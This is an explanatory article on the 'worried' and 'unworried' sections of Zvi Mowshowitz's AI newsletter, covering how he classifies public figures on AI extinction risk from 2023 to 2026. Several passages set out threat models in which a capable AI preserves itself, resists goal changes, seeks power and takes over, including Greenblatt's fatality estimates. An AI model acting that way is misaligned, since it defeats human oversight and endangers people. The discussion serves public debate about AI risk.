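# "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried": two recurring sections in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter

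## The weekly AI roundup and how the two headings began

"People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone" are two section headings in Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence. He uses the first (the "worried section") for public statements by people who fear extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans. He uses the second (the "unworried section") for people who doubt or dismiss that danger. Both sections are small parts of a very long post, and Mowshowitz argues with much of what he quotes in them.

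Mowshowitz publishes on Substack under the name Don't Worry About the Vase. He writes five or more long posts a week, according to the show notes for *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The notes call him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". He described himself more modestly in *AI #1*, the February 2023 roundup that started the series: "I am an amateur here the same way I am one everywhere else."

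Mowshowitz wrote a post about Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft and OpenAI had just released inside the Bing search engine. Sydney had threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter, and Mowshowitz wanted to deal with a browser window full of tabs about it. He meant the post for people who did not know LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the dangers of AI for years. He has continued the series almost weekly since then, and AI #196 came out on 26 November 2026.

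Each roundup opens with a contents list. In *AI #1* it was a numbered list of twenty bare titles. A month later, *AI #4* added a short remark, or tagline, after every title. Some taglines describe the section and others are only jokes. Sometimes a joke continues from one entry to the next, as when the tagline for a section of bad arguments was "They are not taking this seriously" and the one for the closing section of humour was "So why should you?" *AI #27* followed "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" (mundane utility is Mowshowitz's phrase for everyday usefulness) with "Not reliably or robustly, anyway", and *AI #123*, from 2025, still uses this format.

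In *AI #6*, Mowshowitz said he was continuing "the principle of having lots of often very short sections" whenever something seemed worth noticing on its own. He can add a heading like these two for a single item, reword it the next week, or leave it out.

The order of the sections settled early. *AI #2* already had a block on near-term developments, followed by one on the more distant future and the risk that AI wipes out everything worth having. *AI #3* kept this division and gave eight of its 26 sections to "not destroying all value in the universe", though Mowshowitz admitted that the border between the blocks was fuzzy. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" developed in the second block, after the sections on products and job losses and before the jokes section.

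### What Mowshowitz himself expects

A section of AI #1 called "Basics of AI Wiping Out All Value in the Universe, Take 1" sets out Mowshowitz's position in 21 numbered points. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses broadly for any AI powerful enough to transform the world, is physically possible and might come remarkably soon. It could have any end goal (the orthogonality thesis). Whatever the goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent will pursue it better if it preserves itself, stops people from changing the goal, and collects intelligence, resources and power (instrumental convergence). He concludes from these points that a sufficiently capable AGI, if built, would by default kill everyone.

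Avoiding the default means aligning the system, which is giving it the goals its makers intend. He compares this to landing a rocket on the moon, which someone who doesn't know how to aim will miss. He thinks there is only one attempt, because people could no more stop such a system than ants could stop people.

Much of the rest of the list is about how people behave. One claim is that labs make failure more likely by racing each other. Another is that people who join the race to help the responsible company win are mostly fooling themselves, and overlook that the prize would harm whoever wins it. The list also includes the view that anyone working to make AI more capable should consider stopping.

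This is thin as an argument, and he knew it. He wrote that he lacked the space and the skill to justify it fully, and pointed readers to longer treatments by other people. He gives the step from "it would seek power" to "it would kill everyone by default" a sentence or two. The passage is better read as a statement of his position.

Mowshowitz also sounds more certain in AI #1 than he turned out to be. A week later he called such outcomes "highly probable (although not near certain)", especially if AGI came soon. He would take it as great news if an all-knowing oracle told him that the chance was exactly 10%, or even 50%. He still would not relax, because a 10% chance of losing everything ought to dominate anyone's thinking. Letting a 0.001% chance dominate it would mean falling for "Pascal's mugging", in which someone names a huge loss and hopes that nobody looks at how unlikely it is.

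The following week he disagreed with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. Mowshowitz's own figure was at least ten times higher. But both would hold off building AGI at a 10% risk and go ahead at 1%. Mowshowitz said that if he believed Aaronson's number, he would be an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built faster. Even if he granted all of Aaronson's premises, he would still guess about 25%.

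By May 2023, Mowshowitz was saying that he saw many plausible routes to doom and no good path to avoiding it, though no single route looked overwhelmingly likely to him.

A person can expect humanity to survive and still count as "worried" in Mowshowitz's headings. In AI #2, he named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought that things would probably turn out fine, as one of the reasonable people. Mowshowitz did not object to calling that a good take, because Christiano's odds still made the problem hugely important. Mowshowitz seems to draw the line between worried and not worried at a risk in the low single digits of percent, probably much lower than a casual reader of the headings would.

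### Notkilleveryoneism

The words "killing everyone" in the headings come from an earlier coinage. In AI #1, Mowshowitz wrote of "AI Don't-Kill-Everyoneism", which he explained as the desire that AI not kill all people or wipe out all value in the universe. The spelling varied for a few weeks before settling as "notkilleveryoneism".

The word was ugly but useful, because by 2023 people were also using "AI safety", the obvious name for the aim, for work on racist chatbots and on AI that widens inequality. Mowshowitz called those problems very real but different, and complained that they were "hijacking" the term. The GPT-4 launch a month later illustrated his complaint. Under the heading of safety, OpenAI announced that its new model was 82% less likely than the previous one to answer requests for disallowed content. Mowshowitz introduced that passage as about safety "as in not saying bad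 words", and doubted that the method would ever make a model safe in any meaningful sense. He gave the tagline "Short term only" to the approach to AI safety that OpenAI published in April.

A name that spells out the feared event is hard to stretch in this way, but it also leaves out other outcomes. The later headings mention only death, whereas in AI #2 Mowshowitz also asked whether people might survive but lose control of the future, or whether AI might permanently reduce how valuable the future could be. "All value in the universe" had covered those cases, though it sounded odd and drew the objection that there might be aliens. (He replied that he meant "excluding aliens".)

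### From bad takes to worried people

The newsletter had a section for bad arguments before it had one for worried people. In AI #1 the section was called "Bad 'AI Safety' Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho!", and Mowshowitz said at the start that none of the takes was new and that a new group of people had merely latched on to old talking points. It included the investor Marc Andreessen and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected many AGIs to keep one another in check. It also included Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, because he was excited about starting a race.

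Mowshowitz ranked Elon Musk's role in creating OpenAI as the most damaging bad take of all time and gave it the most prominent place in the section. Musk was afraid of AI, and had wanted a counterweight to Google because he did not trust it with the technology. Mowshowitz included him because he thought Musk had reasoned badly, regardless of how worried Musk was, so the entry does not fit well with a view of the section as an early version of the unworried one.

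The economist Robin Hanson objected that the post made it look as though reasonable people were worried and everyone else had bad takes, when the real debate was over how worried to be. Mowshowitz called the complaint very reasonable and printed it. He granted that there were defensible positions everywhere in the range except at "it is almost certainly going to all work out fine". But he did not take back his verdicts that people who dismissed the danger as super unlikely were talking "Obvious Nonsense", and that the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were too in their public statements. He strongly believed that he was not cherry-picking.

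In AI #3 he tried to get the bad takes under control with a numbered list of nearly thirty, which he called a "0th draft". It included the claims that intelligence brings diminishing returns, that the good side has to win the race, and that a language model only outputs words, which cannot hurt anyone. He would list an argument only if he had seen somebody make it in 2023, and he would check that a new one was not already there before covering it. He meant this to shrink the section, since he thought he had by then dealt with most of the classic bad takes, but three weeks later the tagline was "They never stop."

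The draft list, like AI #1, mixes two kinds of people. One entry is a quip by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, that AI will most likely end the world but there will be great companies in the meantime, which does not fit under "not worried". Aaronson, who was not scared, got a long and courteous reply outside the bad-takes section, although two of the entries marked as new (that moral truth will keep a clever AI decent, and that not building AI is the greater risk) look very much like his arguments.

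The good arguments then got their own section. *AI #4*, in March 2023, had "Relatively Reasonable AI NotKillEveryoneism Takes" next to the bad ones. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz dropped "Relatively" from the heading and called it "a happily expanding section". Hanson's complaint may have prompted the new section, but Mowshowitz did not connect the two.

Neither heading is in the contents of AI #4 or AI #5. "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" appears in AI #6, in the first week of April 2023, with the tagline "You don't say?" The previous week's events may have prompted the section. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in Time that the letter did not go far enough. Mowshowitz suddenly had public worry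 to report, much of it from people who were stating a fear more than making an argument. AI #6 kept the sections for reasonable and bad takes and added one named "Enemies of the People", with the tagline "As in, all the people. Some take this position."

The second heading came a little later. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mowshowitz gave Hinton his own heading, "Geoff Hinton is Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and put the rest under "Other People Are Also Worried About AI Killing Everyone". Another section that week covered people worried about AI *before* it kills everyone, with concerns such as lost jobs. A week later, he was using "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone". The word "Other" may well be left over from the Hinton week, though it also reads naturally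 as the second half of a pair. By AI #15, in June, the two headings appeared together in the contents list.

The change from "takes" to "people" removed a judgment from the heading. "Bad takes" gave readers Mowshowitz's verdict before they had seen the argument. The heading "Other People Are Not Worried" only describes what somebody thinks, and Mowshowitz judges the argument in the text below. Hanson would have had little reason to object to the new heading, whatever he thought of the commentary.

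The wording changed again that summer, and by AI #27, at the end of August 2023, the second heading used "Not As Worried". The added "As" makes the heading kinder and more accurate, since someone who puts the risk at 2% still has some worry. It is unclear whether Mowshowitz had either reason in mind.

Both headings are still in use in late 2026, though not every week. The contents lists of AI #193 and AI #194, both from November, have neither heading, and AI #196 has both. Mowshowitz seems to include a section only when he has something to put in it. A week without the headings is still poor evidence that nobody prominent spoke up, because he may have covered the statement elsewhere in the post. For example, the roundup has since added a section called "People Just Say Things". Judging by its name, it collects careless remarks, much as the bad-takes sections did, so an offhand dismissal of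 extinction risk could appear there as easily as in the unworried section.

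## What goes under each heading and how Mowshowitz answers it

Mowshowitz came closest to defining "worried" in a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. He said the worried are people who think that humanity has to act against the danger and that this won't happen on its own. "10% is worried enough," he said, and the group also includes people who put the chance above 99%.

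Mowshowitz sorts people by how they feel about AI replacing humanity as well as by how likely they think it is. Some people expect it to happen and think that would be fine. He doesn't count them among the worried but treats them as a separate group, the "extinctionists".

"Not as worried" is a looser category. Mowshowitz uses it for people who think extinction is unlikely, people who reject the question as silly or dishonest, and optimists who grant some risk but want to go ahead anyway. It can also include people who discuss AI without mentioning extinction.

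The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had asked him about "doomers", meaning people who think the situation is hopeless. Mowshowitz called the word "kind of pejorative", though he said he would own it on occasion. He added that people call Paul Christiano a doomer even though Christiano's estimate is only 10% or 20%. The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* makes a similar case. Its author thinks that outsiders use the label much more than the people it describes, and that in most other fields, giving a group a name it hadn't chosen would seem hostile.

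"Worried" has its own drawback, because it covers both people who put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10% and people who put it at 99%, and the two groups may want very different things done.

### AI #15, June 2023

*AI #15* came out about a week after the heads of the leading AI labs signed a one-sentence public statement on extinction risk. Its worried section has two entries and the tagline "But let's keep our cool, shall we?"

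One entry is about Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British government on AI. According to a headline in The Times, he gave the world two years to save itself. Clifford had actually said that nobody knows when AI will be smarter than people, and that two years was at the extreme end of the predictions. Mowshowitz called the headline a lie, defending Clifford against a newspaper that had exaggerated his worry.

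The other entry is an essay in Time by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that competition among AIs works like natural selection, making them harder to control and favouring selfish behaviour and self-preservation. Mowshowitz agreed and reduced the argument to a warning that anyone who wants to survive should beware when something fitter than them enters the system.

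Robin Hanson objected that evolution made everything on Earth and asked why we should fear AI in particular. Mowshowitz answered that the result would be "a distinct lack of humans", an outcome that bothers him but not Hanson. This answer identifies a difference in their values, but it doesn't show that selection would leave no room for humans. Mowshowitz's shorter version of the argument also omits most of Hendrycks's explanation of how that would happen.

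The unworried section, with the tagline "Because of reasons", has six entries. Mowshowitz is warmest toward the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had said he didn't understand how AI could cause extinction and had asked whom to talk to. Mowshowitz offered to talk to him, and praised him for having already talked to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who was worried.

Mowshowitz was much harsher on Marc Andreessen. He called the arguments in Andreessen's new essay "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author" but didn't say what they were, so the entry didn't help readers judge whether Andreessen was right. He explained at the top of the issue that he had written detailed replies to two posts that week, then deleted them because he decided the replies missed the point. Andreessen's essay was apparently one of the two. Mowshowitz instead passed on a remark that Andreessen was guilty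 of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for guessing at an opponent's motives rather than answering the argument. But in the same entry he promised a theory of what was going on with Andreessen, which sounds a lot like Bulverism too.

The novelist Ada Palmer is in the section because she was worried instead about fair pay for creative people. Mowshowitz did not object to what she said, but he complained that she seemed to assume the dangerous scenarios would never happen.

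Mike Solana, who runs the publication Pirate Wires, thought that hardly anyone outside "a handful of Bay Area rationalists" was really worried, and that the others were lying to seem important. His argument comes to this:

1. People who believed that their own work might end humanity would do everything they could to stop it, which means more than op-eds and open letters.
2. The people at AI labs who signed the statement are still building AI.
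3. So they don't believe what they signed.

Mowshowitz was angry about this, and much of his reply is parody. His one serious answer is that many of these people started building AI because they feared that someone less responsible would build it first, so they could believe in the danger and keep building it. He then put Solana on his "ok we are done here" list, with an exception for when Solana is funny.

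He gave a fuller answer a few sections earlier, where he reprinted commentator Daniel Eth's list of reasons people who fear AI keep working on it. They may think their own research is harmless, that AGI is inevitable, or that it is far away. Mowshowitz added money and career plans to the list. If any of these is a person's real reason, Solana's first premise is false for that person.

Solana could reply that these reasons are very convenient for the people who give them. In AI #27, Mowshowitz quoted a story from the physicist Michael Nielsen about a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of extinction at about 50%. When asked why they still worked there, the person said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". If a belief doesn't change what someone does, it's reasonable to give their signature less weight, but that is far from proof that they lied.

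People were making Solana's argument again in 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke reports one version of the argument, that true believers would be bombing data centres rather than posting on Twitter. He answers that researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. This is good evidence that the early writers meant it, but weaker evidence about executives who joined later.

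The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa suggested a different motive. He said that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, had pushed AI risk to repair their reputation after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire who had funded them. Mowshowitz replied that AI had been their leading cause for years before that. He quoted the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought that if the concern was a con, 10 or 20 years was a very long time to keep it up.

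Giansiracusa had also written that AI might still be an extinction risk and that it was too early to say much about it. Mowshowitz replied that he would accept an argument that the risk is possible but very low and the benefits are worth it, but he wouldn't accept "too early to say" as a reason to relax. This is probably the most useful reply in the section, because an opponent would know from it what to argue.

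The last entry quotes Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who said that you have to stare existential risk in the face "and do it anyways". In reply, Mowshowitz only wondered whether some people think AI might kill everyone and don't let it bother them.

### AI #27, August 2023

Less than three months later, Mowshowitz put Roon at the top of the worried section, with the tagline "Roon, the better critic we need". Roon had written that people who call themselves accelerationists don't believe in AGI. He said anyone who did would see it as a technology that could change the species, and would want to learn to control it while building it quickly. Mowshowitz disagreed with him about how hard this would be, but was happy to have someone to "talk price" with. The phrase comes from an old joke about haggling, and he uses it when both sides agree there is a risk and only have to settle its size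 and how much to give up to reduce it.

He then gave three possibilities for an accelerationist who says there is no extinction risk: they know that AGI is dangerous and are lying, they think it is real and "somehow fully safe", or they don't think it is real. He said that the second position made no sense. But an accelerationist could also think that AGI is real and not fully safe, and that the risk is too small to matter. By Mowshowitz's own standard, that person disagrees with him only about the size of the risk.

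The only other worried entry is a single sentence: "Followers of Gary Marcus are frequently worried." Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models, is in the unworried section a few lines later. He is an odd fit there, since he argued that extremely low estimates of the chance of doom make no sense and that even a modest chance justifies expensive precautions. Mowshowitz approved of this argument.

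Mowshowitz was less patient with a second post, in which Marcus worried about authoritarianism, ranked-choice voting and corporations letting profit drive AI decisions. Mowshowitz answered that profit will drive those decisions by default, and that competition will push everyone to put ruthless AIs in charge. He treated Marcus's concern about profit as a reason for more worry, which seems fair.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, got four words ("Yann LeCun argument watch") and no reply.

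The tagline for the unworried section was "Consciousness?", after a post by Bindu Reddy, head of the company Abacus.ai. Her reasoning was roughly:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if it has its own will and motivation.
2. It will have those only if it becomes conscious.
3. It is close to impossible for AI to become conscious by accident.
4. So for now AI is a tool with an off switch, and the risk is near zero.

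Mowshowitz called this "deeply confused" and disputed the first two premises. People can wrap a model in software that repeatedly prompts it for what a motivated agent would do next, and the model then acts like one, whether or not it is conscious. He described two scenarios that don't require consciousness. In one, somebody releases a future model, GPT-9, into the world of 2023 with a bad open-ended goal. In the other, many AIs compete, and people copy whichever ones are best at gaining resources until AIs hold nearly everything and humans die out. He added that AI becoming conscious would hardly be reassuring, because people would then have made something like themselves but more capable.

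Mowshowitz is right that consciousness is irrelevant. The best point in Reddy's favour is that Mowshowitz didn't really deal with the off switch. By the time people face GPT-9, they will have had GPT-8 and whatever protections they built with it, so they won't be relying on the defences of 2023. Mowshowitz's competition argument is harder to answer, since a company that switches off its AI loses to the ones that don't. But he assumes that humans "do not somehow intervene", and whether they would is a large part of what he and Reddy disagree about.

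Samuel Hammond, a policy writer, asked what happens to society if AI is like X-ray goggles for everyone, one more technology that spreads information. Mowshowitz liked the question and agreed that new technology won't always favour the good guys. He also said that if everyone has AI, nobody controls it and people are still alive, then AI must have stalled not far above its 2023 level. This follows only if powerful AI without controls kills everyone, which Mowshowitz believes.

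### Tone and length

The headings are deadpan, worded like a dull news summary even though their subject is human extinction. Most of the irony is in the taglines. With "Because of reasons," Mowshowitz shows readers what he thinks of the arguments before they have read any.

A count of his own words in the four sections, leaving out everything he quotes, gives these approximate figures:

| Issue | Section | Entries | Mowshowitz's words |
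|---|---|---|---|
| *AI #15* | Worried | 2 | 180 |
| *AI #15* | Unworried | 6 | 660 |
| AI #27 | Worried | 2 | 340 |
| AI #27 | Unworried | 4 | 1,110 |

He wrote more than three times as much about the unworried, mostly because there were more of them. The entry on Reddy takes up about 520 words. Without it, the unworried entries average about 140 words, compared with about 130 for the worried ones.

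The two sections differ more in how harsh Mowshowitz is. In four of the ten unworried entries (Andreessen, Solana, Giansiracusa and Reddy), he harshly criticizes the person or the argument. He doesn't harshly criticize the worried person in any of the four worried entries, where his sharpest lines are about The Times and the accelerationists. Two issues are a small sample.

Mowshowitz can be polite to people who disagree with him, as he was to Ng, Hammond and Roon. He loses patience when they accuse people worried about AI of bad faith, or make an argument he thinks he has already answered many times.

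The count also leaves out replies that he put elsewhere. The writer Rohit Krishnan had argued on a podcast that AI wouldn't kill everyone, and Mowshowitz answered him in the audio section of AI #27, at more than twice the length of his reply to Reddy. Krishnan had said that companies don't deploy systems that have problems. Mowshowitz listed Bing, Bard, ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were all in use despite serious flaws. This answers Krishnan directly, though he could say that companies tolerate those flaws because they aren't deadly. Mowshowitz still praised Krishnan for admitting that he was confused about instrumental convergence.

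### People who are hard to place

Roon's views don't seem to have changed between June and August. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz called him a very good accelerationist thinker who admits that people could easily get themselves killed and wants to go ahead with open eyes. Both quotations fit that description. Roon stressed going ahead in June and the danger in August, and Mowshowitz chose a heading for each quotation based on its emphasis, although the headings refer to people.

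Mowshowitz usually covers other people who build AI and fear it outside these two sections. He put Eth's list under "Have You Tried Not Doing Things That Might Kill Everyone?" and Nielsen's story about the house and car under "Rhetorical Innovation".

People who change sides are also hard to classify. In *AI #156 Part 2*, from February 2026, Mowshowitz was sad about the "recent arc" of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had first made many people worried about AI. Bostrom had written a paper on how much existential risk to accept in order to save people now alive from dying of old age. Mowshowitz put it in its own section, "A Very Bad Paper". Bostrom said he had worked through only one moral viewpoint and didn't endorse it overall, so he may not have changed sides.

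The economist Noah Smith, by contrast, became more worried, and Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom, interviewed him about the change in 2026. In the February issue, Mowshowitz discussed an essay by Smith under "People Will Hand Over Power To The AIs". Neither man appeared in the two paired sections that week.

### Does "everyone" mean everyone?

The headings have no obvious place for people who expect humans to lose control but survive. This omission is part of a wider complaint that the phrase "kill literally everyone" is convenient but inaccurate.

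In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for taking the phrase literally. He says that an AI indifferent to humans would still have a use for the energy in the sun and in living things. It would also have reason to get rid of people because they might build a rival AI.

Christiano disagreed in the comments. He guessed an AI would gain perhaps a billionth or a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a very slight preference for keeping humans alive could save them. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%.

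Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he gives an 85% chance that they care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, and about a 20% chance that slight caring isn't enough. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that they care and that this keeps humans alive. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts extinction from runaway industry at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so expected deaths are about half of humanity. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

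Another commenter under Soares's post made the complaint about honesty, arguing that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the galaxies. The commenter said that if you are sure only of a takeover, it is misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die, as it would be for a climate activist to say that missing the next emissions target will kill everybody.

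Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said his post was only about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that whether AI will care is a separate step in the argument. He also said that everyone's body is still destroyed in the kinds of survival he finds plausible, such as an AI selling stored copies of human brains to aliens, and that he should be able to call that death without qualifying it. This defense applies to the brain copies but not to ordinary people living on under AI rule, which he just thinks is unlikely.

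Greenblatt thinks the disagreement shouldn't change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible whether it brought a 10% or a 90% chance of extinction. If he is right, the exaggeration does little harm to policy, but people who are worried about AI don't need it to make their case either.

Mowshowitz seems to mean "killing everyone" literally. In the February 2026 issue he wrote that once humans hand over power to AIs, humans are "unlikely to long endure" unless there is a very strong argument to the contrary. One such argument might be that AIs would need very few resources to keep people alive, but he doesn't discuss it there. He does distinguish losing control from dying, as in AI #2. A commenter on *Levels of Doom*, a post about the same distinction, vaguely remembers him running Twitter polls on which futures count as "doom", "gloom" or "bloom". But a literal reading of his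 headings puts Greenblatt with the unworried, even though Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about four billion people.

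## What the sections show about elite opinion, 2023 to 2026

The roundup is dated and usually names the speaker, so the two sections are also a rough record of what prominent researchers, executives, officials and commentators have said in public about extinction risk. The table below samples six issues: AI #14 (start of June 2023, the week of the one-sentence extinction statement), AI #37 (November 2023), AI #68 (June 2024), AI #117 (May 2025), the second part of AI #156 (February 2026) and AI #196 (November 2026). The two rows for 2026 give only the taglines.

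| Issue | Worried section | Unworried section |
|---|---|---|
| AI #14, June 2023 | Katja Grace: AI is less like an arms race than a crowd on thin ice. Yoshua Bengio: worried and feels lost. Ajeya Cotra: worried, but AIs might keep humans around. Also Connor Leahy, Jonathan Freedland, Stefan Schubert and others | Jürgen Schmidhuber: AIs will outgrow people, and that is no problem. Robin Hanson: future humans will change anyway, so why favour them over AIs? Andrew Ng: AI will help against pandemics and asteroids. Jeni Tennison: people can already do what AI might do. Gary Marcus: AGI is not close. Brian Chau: progress will slow. Also Roon, Bepis and Eric Schmidt |
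| AI #37, November 2023 | Hobart (second-hand): some apocalypse is due, and AI looks like one | Peter Thiel: human totalitarianism is the greatest danger. Accelerationists: fear of AI is partly fear of capitalism |
| AI #68, June 2024 | Richard Ngo: eleven opinions on AI risk. David Krueger: the plan is now to have AIs solve alignment. Scott Sumner: the familiar world may be ending. Rob Bensinger: how high a chance of doom counts as grim? | Demis Hassabis: accelerationists don't understand the technology |
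| AI #117, May 2025 | Two evangelical Christians: AI could get out of control and take jobs. Krueger: by the time people want a pause, it will be too late | No section |
| AI #156 Part 2, February 2026 | "Or they don't, for unclear reasons" | Jensen Huang |
| AI #196, November 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman | "Some lab employees" |

The most important worried statement of that first week is missing from the table because Mowshowitz didn't put it in the worried section. The statement read that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Mowshowitz himself. He gave it its own heading, "People Signed a Petition Warning AI Might Kill Everyone", and put the other worried statements in the usual section, which he renamed "People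 Are Otherwise Worried About AI Killing Everyone". That section therefore included a Guardian columnist but not the heads of the three leading labs.

The signatures are good evidence for a fairly weak claim. The economist Garett Jones pointed out that "mitigating" is a careful word, since halving a small risk also mitigates it. Another commentator, George McGowan, guessed that the wording was the strongest that the least worried important signatories would accept. Mowshowitz replied that leaving room for a small risk was the point. That is fair, but it means we can't tell from a signature whether the signer puts the risk at 1% or 50%.

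The nine people on the unworried side of AI #14 don't share a view either. In the same issue, Mowshowitz printed a taxonomy by Bensinger, who works on AI risk. In it, some people expect AGI to be weak, slow or easy to regulate. Others think any sufficiently smart mind will be nice, or that it's for the best if AI replaces humanity. Still others think it's unscientific to guess about the future. Marcus and Chau come close to thinking nothing dramatic will happen soon, while Schmidhuber and Hanson expect something dramatic and don't mind it. Roon thought the right amount of worry was clearly not zero, and Bepis, a pseudonymous poster, was worried about people torturing AIs.

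Coding each name in the table by its section heading can misclassify people. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is the only person named in the unworried section of AI #68, but he is there to explain the accelerationists. He had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so a researcher who relied on the headings would wrongly record him as having changed sides.

### Dates and changes of mind

The sections are most useful for checking whether a particular person had taken a position by a particular date. *AI #8*, from April 2023, noted that the fear of AI killing everyone had reached the front page of the Financial Times. *AI #13*, in May, named Bengio and Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister of Israel, as worried, which shows that Bengio was concerned about the issue before he signed the statement.

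It is harder to tell who changed their mind, because that takes two statements by the same person on roughly the same question. Nobody in the table clearly switches sides. Krueger, an AI researcher, was worried in both 2024 and 2025, first about the labs' plan and then about pausing too late. Ng wanted AI to go faster in AI #14, and a week later he was asking whom he should talk to about extinction. He might have changed his mind, or he might just have been disagreeing more politely.

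The 2026 taglines are less useful, because a reader could follow Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, over time, but not "some lab employees". The phrase recalls AI #14, from 2023, which quoted a poster called JJ who said that many OpenAI employees disagreed with the "fear-mongering". JJ's evidence was that more than 400 people had left the company. Mowshowitz responded sarcastically, since some people had left because they were afraid of what OpenAI was building.

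### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* also reports that he left because he was concerned that AI "could kill us all".

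The reactions from inside Anthropic were more surprising than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. paddo gives the alignment lead's estimate of the chance of extinction as over 10% "this decade". That could mean by the end of 2029 or within ten years, and the first is a much stronger claim. Goedecke quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

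Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

Many people also dismissed the warnings. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. Linford (2026), in *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*, summarised a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague. Linford also cited scientists who thought AI-made bioweapons were unlikely to wipe out humanity.

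Some of these people are easy to sort by Mowshowitz's definition of "worried". Hubinger's estimate would qualify him, and anyone who calls the danger a hoax is clearly unworried. The lab staff are harder to sort. Someone who finds a warning vague may still think the danger is real, and a scientist who doubts the bioweapon route may still worry about others. Amodei counts as worried if the test is what he believes, but people who think the labs should stop would hardly accept him as an ally.

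It's also unclear how much opinion changed that month and how much it just got more attention. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, by paddo's count, but those views include people who thought he was being ridiculous. The heads of the labs had also been publishing warnings for a while, though a reader who first heard of them in September might have thought the industry had suddenly become worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post in his newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, traced a series of essays by the leaders of US labs from 2024 up to "An Alien Mind" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

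### Why counting entries doesn't work

Suppose prominent people make 100 public statements about extinction risk in one year, and 20 express worry. The next year they make another 100, and 60 express worry. If an editor prints five from each side both years, readers see an even split each time, although the worried share has tripled.

The printed entries don't show the change because the editor picks five statements of each kind in both years. In the first year, the editor prints 5 of the 20 worried statements (25%) and 5 of the 80 others (about 6%), so a worried statement is four times as likely to be printed. In the second year, the editor prints 5 of 60 (about 8%) and 5 of 40 (12.5%), so a worried statement is only two-thirds as likely to be printed. A reader who knew these rates could calculate the totals, since five entries printed at a rate of 25% must come from 20 statements. Without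 the rates, the reader can't tell whether the five worried entries came from 20 statements or 60.

Mowshowitz doesn't print equal numbers of statements from each side, as AI #117 shows. But he doesn't report how many he saw and left out, so we can't infer from his counts how common each view was among elites. There is also reason to think that the share he prints differs between the sides and has changed over time.

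Mowshowitz's own view is the most obvious possible source of bias in the sections. He signed the extinction statement, and he wrote in *AI #68* that when he sees someone unworried, he assumes by default that the person doesn't really believe in AGI. That assumption may make him more likely to notice unworried people who fit it. He may also print a bad argument because he enjoys answering it, and skip a sensible person who puts the risk at 1% and has nothing new to add.

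The sections also depend on where Mowshowitz looks. Much of AI #14 consists of posts from Twitter (now X), which favours people who post a lot. Roon, for example, gets more space in the early issues than most heads of companies. Nearly everything is in English, though in AI #37 he passed on a reader's report about a Chinese overview paper that apparently treated alignment as an incidental engineering problem. Chinese lab leaders may be missing partly because they have said less. Parekh asked whether China was writing the same kind of risk essays as the American labs and concluded that it wasn't. That makes the language bias a bit less serious for this group, but public silence is poor evidence of what people think, especially in China.

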